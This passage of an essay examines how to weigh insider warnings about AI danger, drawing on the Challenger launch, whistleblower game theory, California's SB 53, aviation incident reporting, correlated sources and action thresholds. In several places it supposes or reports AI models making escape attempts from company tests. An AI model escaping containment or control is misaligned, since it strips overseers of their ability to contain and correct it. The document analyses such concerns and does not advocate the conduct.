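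Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, described what happened next in testimony published with the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. NASA asked for more data to show that the temperature by itself made the problem more serious than Thiokol had previously said. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Its managers then said the temperature evidence was "inconclusive" and they therefore recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

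Normally a contractor had to show that its part was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that before the Challenger launch they had to prove it was unsafe. The data were inconclusive, which would have delayed the launch under the usual rule but allowed it under the new one. The engineers could hardly have proved the danger, since no shuttle had flown in such cold. Anyone who demands proof before acting on a warning will miss most dangers outside past experience, however good the people giving the warnings are.

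The warning also weakened as it moved up the chain of command. After an earlier call that afternoon, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to pass the matter to the next level. The commission concluded that the most senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

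The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch of the space shuttle Challenger was a mistake made by people who thought they were acting properly. She had begun studying the accident as an example of misconduct, believing that NASA's managers had taken a gamble to keep to their schedule and silenced the engineers who objected. More than a year into the work, as Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster*, she examined the three most controversial cases in which managers had supposedly broken NASA's rules, and found that the managers had followed the rules. She started again, and based her conclusion on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents.

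Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, the engineers looked for the cause and fixed it, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Even Boisjoly had taken part. He told the Rogers Commission that some test results had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions.

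Vaughan's account explains a kind of silence that fear can't. People who no longer see a problem as dangerous have nothing to report, so promising them protection won't produce a warning. It would help more to write down in advance what would count as alarming, and later compare current practice with the original limit. Pressure may still play a part, since a manager can follow every rule and still pressure a contractor. But staff at an AI company who see escape attempts every week could also easily stop seeing them as dangerous. A newcomer may notice what colleagues have stopped noticing, or may be alarmed by something they have good reason to ignore. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so an outsider could read his alarm either way.

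### When a complaint gives the complainant away

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows how a regulator who promises to investigate every complaint, and to investigate only when there is one, can fail to get employees to speak up. The model has a regulator, a manager who may be breaking the rules, and an employee who knows whether the manager is.

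1. The regulator announces how often she will inspect after a complaint, and how often without one.
2. The manager decides whether to break the rules, and threatens to punish the employee if inspectors arrive.
3. The employee decides whether to complain.
4. The regulator inspects or stays away, and the manager carries out his threat if she inspects.

The manager never sees the complaint, but he can use an inspection to guess whether the employee made one. Suppose the regulator inspects 80% of the time after a complaint and 2% of the time without one, so an inspection is 40 times as likely if she complained. If the manager had thought there was a 10% chance that she would, the arrival of inspectors raises his estimate to 82%. If the regulator instead inspects 20% of the time without a complaint, an inspection is only 4 times as likely after a complaint, and his estimate rises only to 31%,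 so she can plausibly deny complaining.

The random inspections also make threats more damaging to the manager who makes them. To keep the employee quiet, he must be ready to punish her whenever inspectors come, even when she has said nothing. Punishing her hurts him too, because he may lose a good engineer or face a lawsuit. With 2% random inspections he rarely has to punish anyone, but with 20% he has to do it ten times as often.

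One of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical examples shows how much this matters. Breaking the rules is worth 5 to the manager, an inspection costs him 10 if he is guilty, and each unit of punishment he inflicts costs him 20. The employee gains 4 from an inspection that she asked for and 1 from an inspection that she didn't ask for. If r is the size of the threatened punishment, then under the 80% and 2% policy she complains when

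0.80 × (4 − r) ≥ 0.02 × (1 − r)

so any threat above about 4.1 silences her.

| | Inspects 80% and 2% | Inspects 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Threat needed to silence the employee | 4.1 | 5 |
| Manager's expected loss if he silences her | 1.8 | 22 |
| Manager's expected loss if she complains | 8 | 8 |
| Manager's gain from breaking the rules | 5 | 5 |
| Result | He breaks the rules and nobody complains | He obeys the rules |

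Nobody complains under either policy, but for opposite reasons. With the same payoffs, the regulator could also inspect less, choosing only half of the companies that draw complaints and just over 5% of the others, and the manager would still obey the rules. Ignoring some complaints lets her keep the ratio between the two inspection rates low without inspecting so many innocent companies, even though it looks like negligence.

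A regulator who can't observe misconduct can still learn about it from how complaints change. She should first add enough random inspections that people start to complain, and then raise the inspection rates for companies with and without complaints in the same proportion. Suppose she raises them from 40% and 10% to 80% and 20%, and the share of companies with a complaint falls from 30% to 18%. The ratio between the rates is still 4, so employees are no more afraid to complain than before, and in the model a complaint changes only if the manager's conduct has changed. At least 12% of all the companies must therefore have stopped breaking the rules. The true figure could be higher, because some managers whose employees never complained may have stopped as well.

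The rule works even if some employees make false accusations to hurt an honest manager, which random inspections can make easier. But it needs a regulator who keeps to both rates she promised, and enough time for managers to respond. A single count of complaints cannot show how much misconduct there is, because any count is compatible with any amount.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe one real case. Until 2004, the British panel that polices company accounts investigated only after a complaint, and it received about 4 complaints a year. It then began reviewing roughly 180 to 270 companies a year, whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. An auditor could now report a client without being the obvious suspect. But European accounting standards changed at about the same time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case an anecdote.

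*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence, from a field experiment. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two Bangladeshi clothing factories. They asked some workers directly whether their supervisors had harassed them. For others, the survey recorded a random share of answers as "yes" whatever the worker said, so a leaked "yes" would not show that the worker had reported harassment. Because the researchers knew the size of that share, they could still estimate how many workers had really said "yes". For example, if the survey set 20% of answers to "yes" and 24% of all recorded answers were "yes", the estimate would be (24 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 5%.

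When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. With the protected method, the estimates were 5.7% and 7.7%. Neither friendly conversation beforehand nor leaving out the name of the worker's team made a significant difference. The researchers couldn't confirm individual reports, but the workers had little to gain from inventing them.

The same problem arises at an AI company when only five people know about a worrying test. If one of them reports it through an anonymous hotline and inspectors ask for that test a week later, the hotline's anonymity won't protect that person. An inspector who regularly asks every company for a random selection of its tests would give all five some protection.

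### Are the AI warnings marketing?

A claim that a product could end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics accuse them of hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Critics also say the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people to capture its regulators. Rules can help a big company because it can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $100 million.

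The record on regulation is mixed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but that law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it seems poorly suited to crushing small rivals. The industry also fought the stricter SB 1047, as the title of The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) suggests. Companies that wanted regulation for its own sake would have had less reason to resist, though a company may want mild rules to avoid harsh ones.

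The September warning went badly if it was meant as marketing. Axios reported that the AI companies were already panicking about public hostility and feared losing control of the politics. Coxon's posts had 142 million views in about a day and a half. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called a briefing on AI's dangers, and even Senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China, said that AI needed guardrails. The companies might have misjudged a campaign's effect, but it's hard to see why they would have chosen a departing employee to tell the public that they were behaving irresponsibly.

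The charge of self-interest is most convincing when the speaker is an executive who raises money based on what the technology might become. Amodei may well believe his warnings, but he would have reasons to give them even if he didn't. Hubinger and Marks have a smaller incentive of the same kind, because safety teams get more staff and influence when people take the danger seriously.

It is also unclear how much Hubinger and Marks risked by speaking. Their chief executive publicly agreed with most of Coxon's message a few days later. The blog post *More on SB 53* argues that the leading labs have always thought of their work as potentially catastrophic, and that this attitude has spread to their employees. Saying that AI could kill everyone may carry very little risk at such a company, and a safety researcher who wasn't worried might be under more pressure to explain why. The same statement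 would be a much riskier signal to send at a company whose leaders mock the idea.

Hubinger's statement about Anthropic itself is harder to explain as marketing, because an employee who wants to impress investors has no obvious reason to say the company lacks a plan for controlling its future product. That admission deserves more weight than his general statement about extinction, and outsiders can also ask Anthropic to produce the plan.

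People usually give up more by resigning than by posting, but how much varies. Coxon left a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world shortly before its expected stock listing. He also gained a huge audience, and engineers with his experience can find other work. To judge how strong a signal his resignation was, an outsider would need to know how much stock he left behind and whether he had another job lined up.

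The cost was clearer for Daniel Kokotajlo, who left his governance job at OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the stock. His refusal is still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. The Markup reported that he later alleged he had seen a breach of the company's internal safety procedures.

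Kokotajlo's refusal of that much money is strong evidence that he wanted to be free to speak, and it makes the marketing explanation very unlikely in his case. It has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right.

Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Signing was much less risky than resigning, since no company could easily dismiss that many people. But the letter makes it harder to argue that only a few attention-seekers are worried.

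### Stock, contracts and the law

Most of the people who could give a warning own part of the company they would be warning about. In September Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own listing. If a warning cut the value of a $2 trillion company by 1%, its shareholders would together lose $20 billion, but an engineer with $5 million in stock would lose only $50,000. She probably has more to fear from being dismissed, because she would forfeit the shares she hasn't earned yet.

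Listing on a stock exchange also gives a company a reason to disclose risks. American companies must describe their risks in the prospectus they give investors, and Nolan notes that these may have to include existential ones. Investors can sue over omitted risks, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A warning about human extinction in a prospectus would therefore help protect the company from lawsuits, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, because it would be about as likely to appear whether or not the danger was real. Leaving out a danger that the company's own staff had described in public would be more informative.

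Contracts can silence people more completely than stock can. OpenAI's old exit agreement forbade former employees to mention that it existed, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction. Booth (2025) reports that concerns among OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff about restrictive agreements helped lead to the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law gives different employees different rights. Any employee of a covered developer can report a violation of the law to the authorities, for example if the company fails to report a critical safety incident or misleads the public about its safety framework. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger when no one has broken a law, and they must have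 reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Those options don't include posting on X or talking to a reporter, so SB 53 would do little for an employee who followed Coxon's example.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and tell their boards about the reports every quarter. These requirements address the fear of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees, as well as the sense of futility that a quarter of them described.

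Critics mainly complain that the law covers too few people and dangers. It leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier draft included them, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the protections. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener to explain the amendments, he said he couldn't recall the details.

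The legal definition of catastrophe can also leave would-be whistleblowers unprotected. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who foresees 49 deaths may have no protection, while New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. An engineer with a bad feeling about a model can't predict how many people it would kill, so those with the vaguest warnings get the least protection. They may use the anonymous channel if they are acting in good faith. But if the company identifies and punishes them, they can sue under the new provisions only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

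The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee might deter retaliation better, but commentators disagree about how much it could achieve. The Institute for Law & AI says a whistleblower who wins can get damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive cases. Until a court settles the question, employees deciding whether to speak will have to allow for the possibility that they couldn't recover those damages.

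*More on SB 53* criticizes the provisions from the other direction, warning that they have serious side effects and pointing out that California already had substantial protections for whistleblowers. Protection can encourage weak or malicious reports along with good ones, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. This is a smaller problem when reports go to an investigator who can examine the evidence than when they go straight to the public. But the Institute for Law & AI doubts that California's agencies have the expertise or powers to follow up, and employees who expect nothing to happen have little reason to risk reporting.

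### What pilots get for being candid

Aviation offers people something in return for reporting danger. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach to the airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their company, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports.

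NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

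Pilots benefit from filing reports, and this affects what they report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a good reason to file, because the report can protect against a penalty, but one who notices a confusing chart and breaks no rule has less to gain. The number of altitude reports therefore can't show how often pilots stray, or whether it is happening more often. NASA also doesn't verify most reports, and it can't ask a pilot more questions once it has removed the pilot's name. The system is good at revealing that a problem exists, but investigators need other data to measure it.

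AI companies could copy parts of aviation's system for reporting safety incidents. An engineer who accidentally gave a model internet access might admit it sooner if she could report it to a body that can't punish her and be protected from a penalty in return. But anonymity is harder to achieve than in aviation, because thousands of crews fly the same aircraft on the same routes, while a description of an unusual break-out might fit only one model and a team of six people.

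The immunity also works better for people who report their own mistakes than for people who report someone else's. A pilot who reports her own mistake mainly fears the regulator, which can promise not to punish her. But if an AI researcher reports that executives ignored a failed test, she mainly fears those executives, and a regulator's promise can't stop them from quietly giving her worse projects. The executives also wouldn't qualify for immunity on aviation's terms if they had ignored the test on purpose.

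## Combining several warnings from connected sources

One worried employee may be mistaken, spiteful or unusually nervous, so people take a warning more seriously when colleagues repeat it. How much more weight it deserves depends on what each new person adds to what the others have said.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose two engineers each warn about 50% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, so each warning has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they reach their conclusions separately, both will warn about 25% of the dangerous systems (half of 50%) and 1% of the harmless ones (a tenth of 10%). The likelihood ratio for the pair is then 25, or 5 × 5. But if the second engineer just repeats the first, both will warn about 50% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones, and the ratio is still 5.

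Multiplying is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the system was dangerous, one engineer's warning wouldn't help you guess whether the other would warn too. Two good engineers will still often agree, because both are responding to the same danger. But colleagues may violate this condition by also making the same mistakes, since they read the same test logs, had similar training, talk over lunch and worry about the same scenarios.

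*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes between sources who share evidence, sources who confer and sources who share a background. In one of its examples, you think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and your friends don't always pass them on correctly. When one friend tells you to expect a storm, the probability rises to 68%. A second friend who saw a different weather report raises it to 82%, but one who saw the same report raises it only to 76%. The second friend still helps, because their agreement makes it less likely that the first got the report wrong. But however many friends pass on that one report, the probability can't rise above 80%, because the report itself is wrong 20% of the time. Similarly, a hundred employees who have read the same test results can establish what the results were, but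 not that the test was sound.

### What two dozen warnings are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of connected sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If there are n reports and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then

effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

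If each report has an error variance of σ², the average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m, and the average of n correlated reports has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. It is exact when the signals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and every pair has the same correlation. For yes-or-no warnings, it is only a rough guide.

Suppose 24 people each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the warnings are independent, they multiply the odds of danger by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3, they count as 24 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.3), or about three independent warnings, and multiply the odds by about 8.

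| Correlation ρ | Effective number of reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 17 million | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 155 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2% |

Even a small correlation between warnings removes most of the apparent evidence in a large group. As the group grows, its combined warnings approach the weight of 1/ρ independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between any two warnings. At a correlation of 0.3, warnings from a company's entire staff could never count for more than about 3.3 independent reports.

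Nobody has published a value of ρ for the staff of AI companies, but experts in other fields often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. At that value, the thirteen are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters under the formula. This figure is probably too low, because the formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, and good forecasters also agree when they are right.

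A low correlation isn't always a good sign, because random guesses are also uncorrelated with other people's judgments. An AI company could estimate the correlation, ρ, by having staff separately score old tests whose outcomes it knows, then checking how often they made the same mistakes.

### Two kinds of cascade

People who learn one another's views one at a time can end up agreeing on the basis of very little evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory behind this, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch helped to found in 1992. Its example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose each in turn must decide whether to sign a letter saying that a model is dangerous. All three start out thinking the model is as likely to be dangerous as not. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time,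 and can see whether the people before them signed, but not why.

1. Ann follows her own evidence and signs.
2. Bob also signs if his evidence points to danger. If it points to safety, it cancels Ann's, so he tosses a coin.
3. If both have signed, Carol should sign whatever her own evidence suggests, because Ann saw signs of danger and Bob probably did too.

Everyone after Carol is in the same position and also signs. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore what they know because the choices of those before them seem to outweigh it. The first two signatures multiply the odds of danger by about 3, and later ones add nothing. If the letter that more than 1,300 AI employees signed in July had come about this way, all but the first two signatures would provide no evidence.

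If private evidence is right with probability p, the cascade ends on the correct answer with probability

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each signatory deciding alone has a 70% chance of being right, a group whose members see only one another's signatures has only about a 75% chance. If they could also see one another's evidence, a large enough group would almost certainly get the right answer.

One new public test result may reverse an information cascade, because its members know that the consensus rests on little evidence. The same result would hardly move a thousand people who each had separate evidence. Another sign of a cascade is that late joiners mention who else has signed instead of what they have seen themselves. Asking people for a probability helps, because a signature doesn't show how sure they are, and with a fine enough scale each answer still reflects a little of the person's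 own evidence. The order in which people speak also matters. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from the most junior to the most senior so that the juniors wouldn't simply follow the seniors.

Hubinger and Marks spoke up after Coxon, but they weren't in Carol's position because both had their own access to Anthropic's work. Hubinger also gave a number and described a missing plan, so his post contained much more information than a signature would have.

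*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a broader process, the availability cascade. People judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind, so a claim can seem more plausible just because they keep hearing it. Some believe it because others appear to, and others only pretend to agree because they want approval. The paper's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, on the site of an old chemical dump. If two residents said the place was dangerous, a third who had doubts might agree in public so as not to seem stupid or callous. A fourth might then count three alarmed neighbours and become alarmed too, though she would have felt safe if she had heard the third one's doubts.

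The clearest sign of this is a gap between what people say in public and what they say in private or would say in a secret ballot. A company could look for this gap with the protected survey method that researchers used in the Bangladeshi factories. New evidence may also have less effect here than in a purely informational cascade, because people who change their minds still have a reason to keep quiet.

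Kuran and Sunstein chose cases in which they thought the public had exaggerated a small risk, so their article can't show how often widespread alarm is mistaken. They also point out that social pressure can lead people to dismiss a grave danger.

### When agreement makes doubtful witnesses credible

Agreement can also be a reason to trust witnesses whom nobody would trust individually. *Testimony* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) analyses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make an unlikely story more credible than a likely one.

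Suppose a model escaped in one of a company's sealed tests, and two anonymous employees both name the same test. Each has a 50% chance of knowing which test it was, and otherwise picks one at random.

| Number of tests | Chance the claim is true after one report | After two matching reports | Chance that each witness knows, after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 93% | 85% |
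| 100 | 50% | 99% | 98% |

A single report that names a test is less convincing when there are a hundred tests than when there are two, because the named test was much less likely to be the right one to begin with. But if two people name the same test out of a hundred, that is strong evidence that they know something. If they were guessing, they would match only once in a hundred times, compared with half the time if there were two tests.

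Someone who knows nothing could easily say "This model is dangerous", so ten people agreeing on that is much weaker evidence than two people separately giving the same date, barrier and type of failure. An investigator should therefore ask each witness for such details before the witnesses can discuss them with each other.

The result depends on the witnesses being independent, because two people who have heard the same rumour will also name the same test. Each report must also provide some support by itself. Poston (2021) explains in *Coherence & Confirmation* that philosophers usually take the formal results to mean that agreement can't create support if none of the reports provides any. A report that provides no support has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying such ratios together still gives 1. The employees in the example meet this condition because each has an even chance of knowing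 the answer. McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that when an improbable story has damaged a witness's credibility, a second independent witness who tells the same story can "give back" some of it.

### When many accusations mean little

Requiring several accusations before acting can make each accusation less informative, even though it seems a sensible protection against false ones. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) describes a manager who has two opportunities to break the rules, where a different employee would witness each offence. Neither employee can prove anything. Anyone who accuses the manager risks retaliation, which is worse if he is acquitted, and some employees have grudges. A judge convicts him if it is likely enough that he committed at least one offence.

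1. When the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if both employees accuse the manager. If one accusation were sometimes enough, two would make conviction certain, and the manager would never dare to offend. But a judge who knew that he never offended would have no reason to convict him.
2. The manager therefore commits at most one offence, so that at most one employee has anything to report.
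3. An employee who saw an offence realises that her colleague probably saw nothing and may not back her up, so she is less willing to accuse him.
4. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that his colleague did. If he has a grudge, he is more willing to make a false accusation, because it has a better chance of succeeding.

As the punishment grows relative to what the manager gains by offending, employees who saw an offence and employees who didn't become almost equally likely to accuse him, so the likelihood ratio of an accusation falls towards 1. Offences also become common. More witnesses make this worse. The judge then convicts only if all of them accuse the manager, and even their combined accusations are less informative than those of a smaller group. If the manager has only one opportunity to offend and there is only one witness, however, a severe punishment makes the accusation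 highly informative.

It helps to judge each alleged offence separately, so that every accusation adds the same amount to the chance of conviction. The manager then has no reason to stop at one offence, and an employee no longer needs a colleague's support. A milder punishment can also make reports more informative, although a manager who does offend may then do so more than once. Keeping complaints hidden until a second one arrives doesn't solve the problem. Pei and Strulovici point out that it would protect honest accusers from retaliation but would also let dishonest ones accuse people with impunity.

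Several of the assumptions don't fit the November report. In Pei and Strulovici's model, the manager deliberately limits how many people have something to report, and each offence has only one witness. At an AI company, dozens of people may see the same alarming test, so a worried employee can expect colleagues to have seen it too. Test logs can also confirm or refute what employees say, whereas the accusations in the model are unverifiable. Finally, the result requires a severe punishment that depends on many people speaking up, and asking to see the logs is not a severe punishment.

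The model fits the complaint about executives better. Suppose an executive overrules safety advice on several occasions, each known to a different employee, and the board will dismiss him only if many people complain. Each employee then has reason to fear being the only one to complain. The board would learn more by examining each decision separately.

### Counting sources and resignations

Suppose the "more than two dozen sources" in the November report were 24 people, 12 from each company, who all gave warnings. If ρ were 0.3 within each company and zero between the companies, the 24 warnings would count as 5.6 reports instead of 3, and would multiply the odds by about 48 instead of 8. But people move between these companies, as Coxon did, and read the same research, so the correlation between companies is unlikely to be zero.

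A count of worried people is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people the reporter approached and how many disagreed. Suppose 30% of employees would tell a reporter they were afraid if the danger were real, and 15% would if it were not. Each report of fear then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each employee's statement that they aren't afraid has a ratio of 70 ÷ 85, or about 0.82. If we treat the employees' answers as independent, 24 who are afraid and 16 who aren't are very strong evidence of danger. If 86 say they aren't afraid, the evidence roughly cancels out, and if 136 do, it points towards safety overall.

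People who refuse to talk belong in neither group, since many of them may be afraid of retaliation. A reporter investigating a problem has good reason to seek out people who know about it, so the sources won't be a random sample. But at a company with thousands of employees, a persistent reporter could probably find two dozen frightened people whether or not the danger was real. Mills did report that insiders disagreed about whether the problems could be fixed, which is more useful than a report of unanimous agreement.

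The choice of people to quote can narrow the range of views further. Kuran and Sunstein argue that editors tend to pick commentators whose opinions are close to their own. During the Love Canal scare, most of the opinions in the media's apparent debate differed only on the details of a massive clean-up.

It also matters whether the sources saw different things. If 24 people describe the same three tests, there are three pieces of evidence, and the extra witnesses mainly help to establish what happened in each test. Reporters can't always publish such details without exposing someone, but they could say how many sources had first-hand knowledge and how many separate incidents they described. Otherwise readers have to trust that the reporter allowed for the overlap. Pilditch and colleagues show that allowing for overlap is hard even in theory. If you hear about the storm only from Danny, who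 has spoken to both friends, you can't use the standard Bayesian method to work out how much weight to give his word unless you already know how he treats what friends tell him when they saw the same weather report.

Axios' *What if they're right?* counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. It argued that one or two would be easy to dismiss as outliers, but that similar warnings from several top executives at several companies were not. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the fear is one person's eccentricity. But the number is little evidence of danger until someone compares it with how many people had the same access and stayed because they weren't worried. Some worried people also stay, as Hubinger and Marks did. And because a running total of resignations can't fall, it will grow over the years even if the danger doesn't.

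### One outsider or ten more colleagues

Suppose a reporter has 24 warnings from colleagues. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The reporter can either find ten more colleagues who agree or get a report from one outside evaluator. The outsider's warning also has a likelihood ratio of 2, but its errors are unrelated to the colleagues'.

| Warnings | Effective number of reports | Odds multiplied by |
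|---|---|---|
| 24 colleagues | 3.04 | 8.2 |
| 34 colleagues | 3.12 | 8.7 |
| 24 colleagues and one outsider | 4.04 | 16.4 |

The outsider doubles the odds, while the ten colleagues raise them by only about 6%. Even an unlimited number of colleagues could not match the outsider, because they would multiply the original odds by only about 10. Broomell and Budescu cite similar work by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who found that adding an expert who disagrees more often with the group can be better than adding the most accurate one available.

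An evaluator from another organisation may not be independent. If the company chooses the tests and supplies the logs, the evaluator may repeat the company's mistakes. Evaluators may also have trained with the company's staff and share their fears. Even if the evaluator's errors had a correlation of 0.1 with each colleague's, the 25 reports would multiply the odds by about 11.6, well above the 8.7 from ten extra colleagues.

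A second report from the same source is sometimes worth more than one from a new source. Bovens and Hartmann showed this for measuring devices of uncertain reliability. A device that produces only noise will seldom give the same result repeatedly, so a repeated result is a reason to trust it. If nobody knows whether an evaluator's test works, running it again may be more useful than running another untried test.

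The evaluator might also find nothing wrong. If that finding were half as likely when the danger was real as when it was not, its likelihood ratio would be ½, and the colleagues' factor of 8 would fall to about 4.

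## How likely a danger must be before acting is justified

In the earlier example, 24 warnings from connected colleagues raised the probability of danger from 1% to 8%. Whether 8% is enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting and how much harm it would prevent.

### The action threshold

Suppose a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and prevents a share e of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the company pays C for certain and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L, the part that the precaution doesn't prevent. The precaution is worth taking if

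C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, so the condition is

p > C / (eL)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If C is larger than eL, the threshold is above 100%, so the precaution is never worth taking.

In an invented example, a new model might cause $10 billion of damage, and the company puts the probability at 1%.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Action threshold | Expected saving at 1% |
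|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | $2 million | 50% | 0.04% | $50 million |
| Two-month delay | $60 million | 70% | 0.86% | $70 million |
| Shutting the project down | $1 billion | 100% | 10% | $100 million |

At a 1% chance of danger, the check is well worth doing, but the shutdown costs ten times what it can be expected to save. Even at 8%, the shutdown would cost more than it could be expected to save.

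The delay looks worthwhile at 1% only if the company has taken no other precaution. Suppose it has already paid for the check, which prevents 50% of the loss, and adding the delay would raise that to 70%. The delay then prevents only an extra 20 percentage points of the loss, so the probability needed to justify it rises to 3%. Someone who compares each precaution with doing nothing can end up paying several times to prevent the same harm.

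The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If $500 million of the $10 billion would fall on the company and the rest on other people, a company that considered only its own losses would need a probability of 17%, instead of 0.86%, to choose the delay. The company and the public could therefore disagree about the delay even if they agreed about the danger. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Anyone who couldn't recover from the larger loss should act at a lower probability, which is why people buy fire insurance that costs more than the average payout.

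### The medical version

Doctors face the same problem when they aren't sure that a patient has a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when a doctor should treat, when to leave the patient alone, and when to test first. If treatment does a sick patient a net benefit B and a healthy patient a net harm H, and no test is available, the doctor should treat when

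p > H / (H + B)

This is the same rule in different terms. If treatment costs C whether or not the patient is ill, then H = C and B = eL − C, so the fraction becomes C / (eL).

Suppose B is 9 and H is 1, so the doctor should treat above 10%. Now a test becomes available that detects 80% of cases, wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and does 0.05 units of harm itself. Testing is better than leaving the patient alone if

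p × 0.8 × 9 > (1 − p) × 0.1 × 1 + 0.05

which is true when p is above about 2%. Testing is better than treating at once if the harm it spares healthy patients is greater than the benefit that sick patients miss, plus the harm of the test:

(1 − p) × 0.9 × 1 > p × 0.2 × 9 + 0.05

This is true when p is below about 31%. The doctor should do nothing below 2%, test between 2% and 31%, and treat without testing above 31%. At 5%, a doctor who considered only whether to treat would send the patient home without a worthwhile test.

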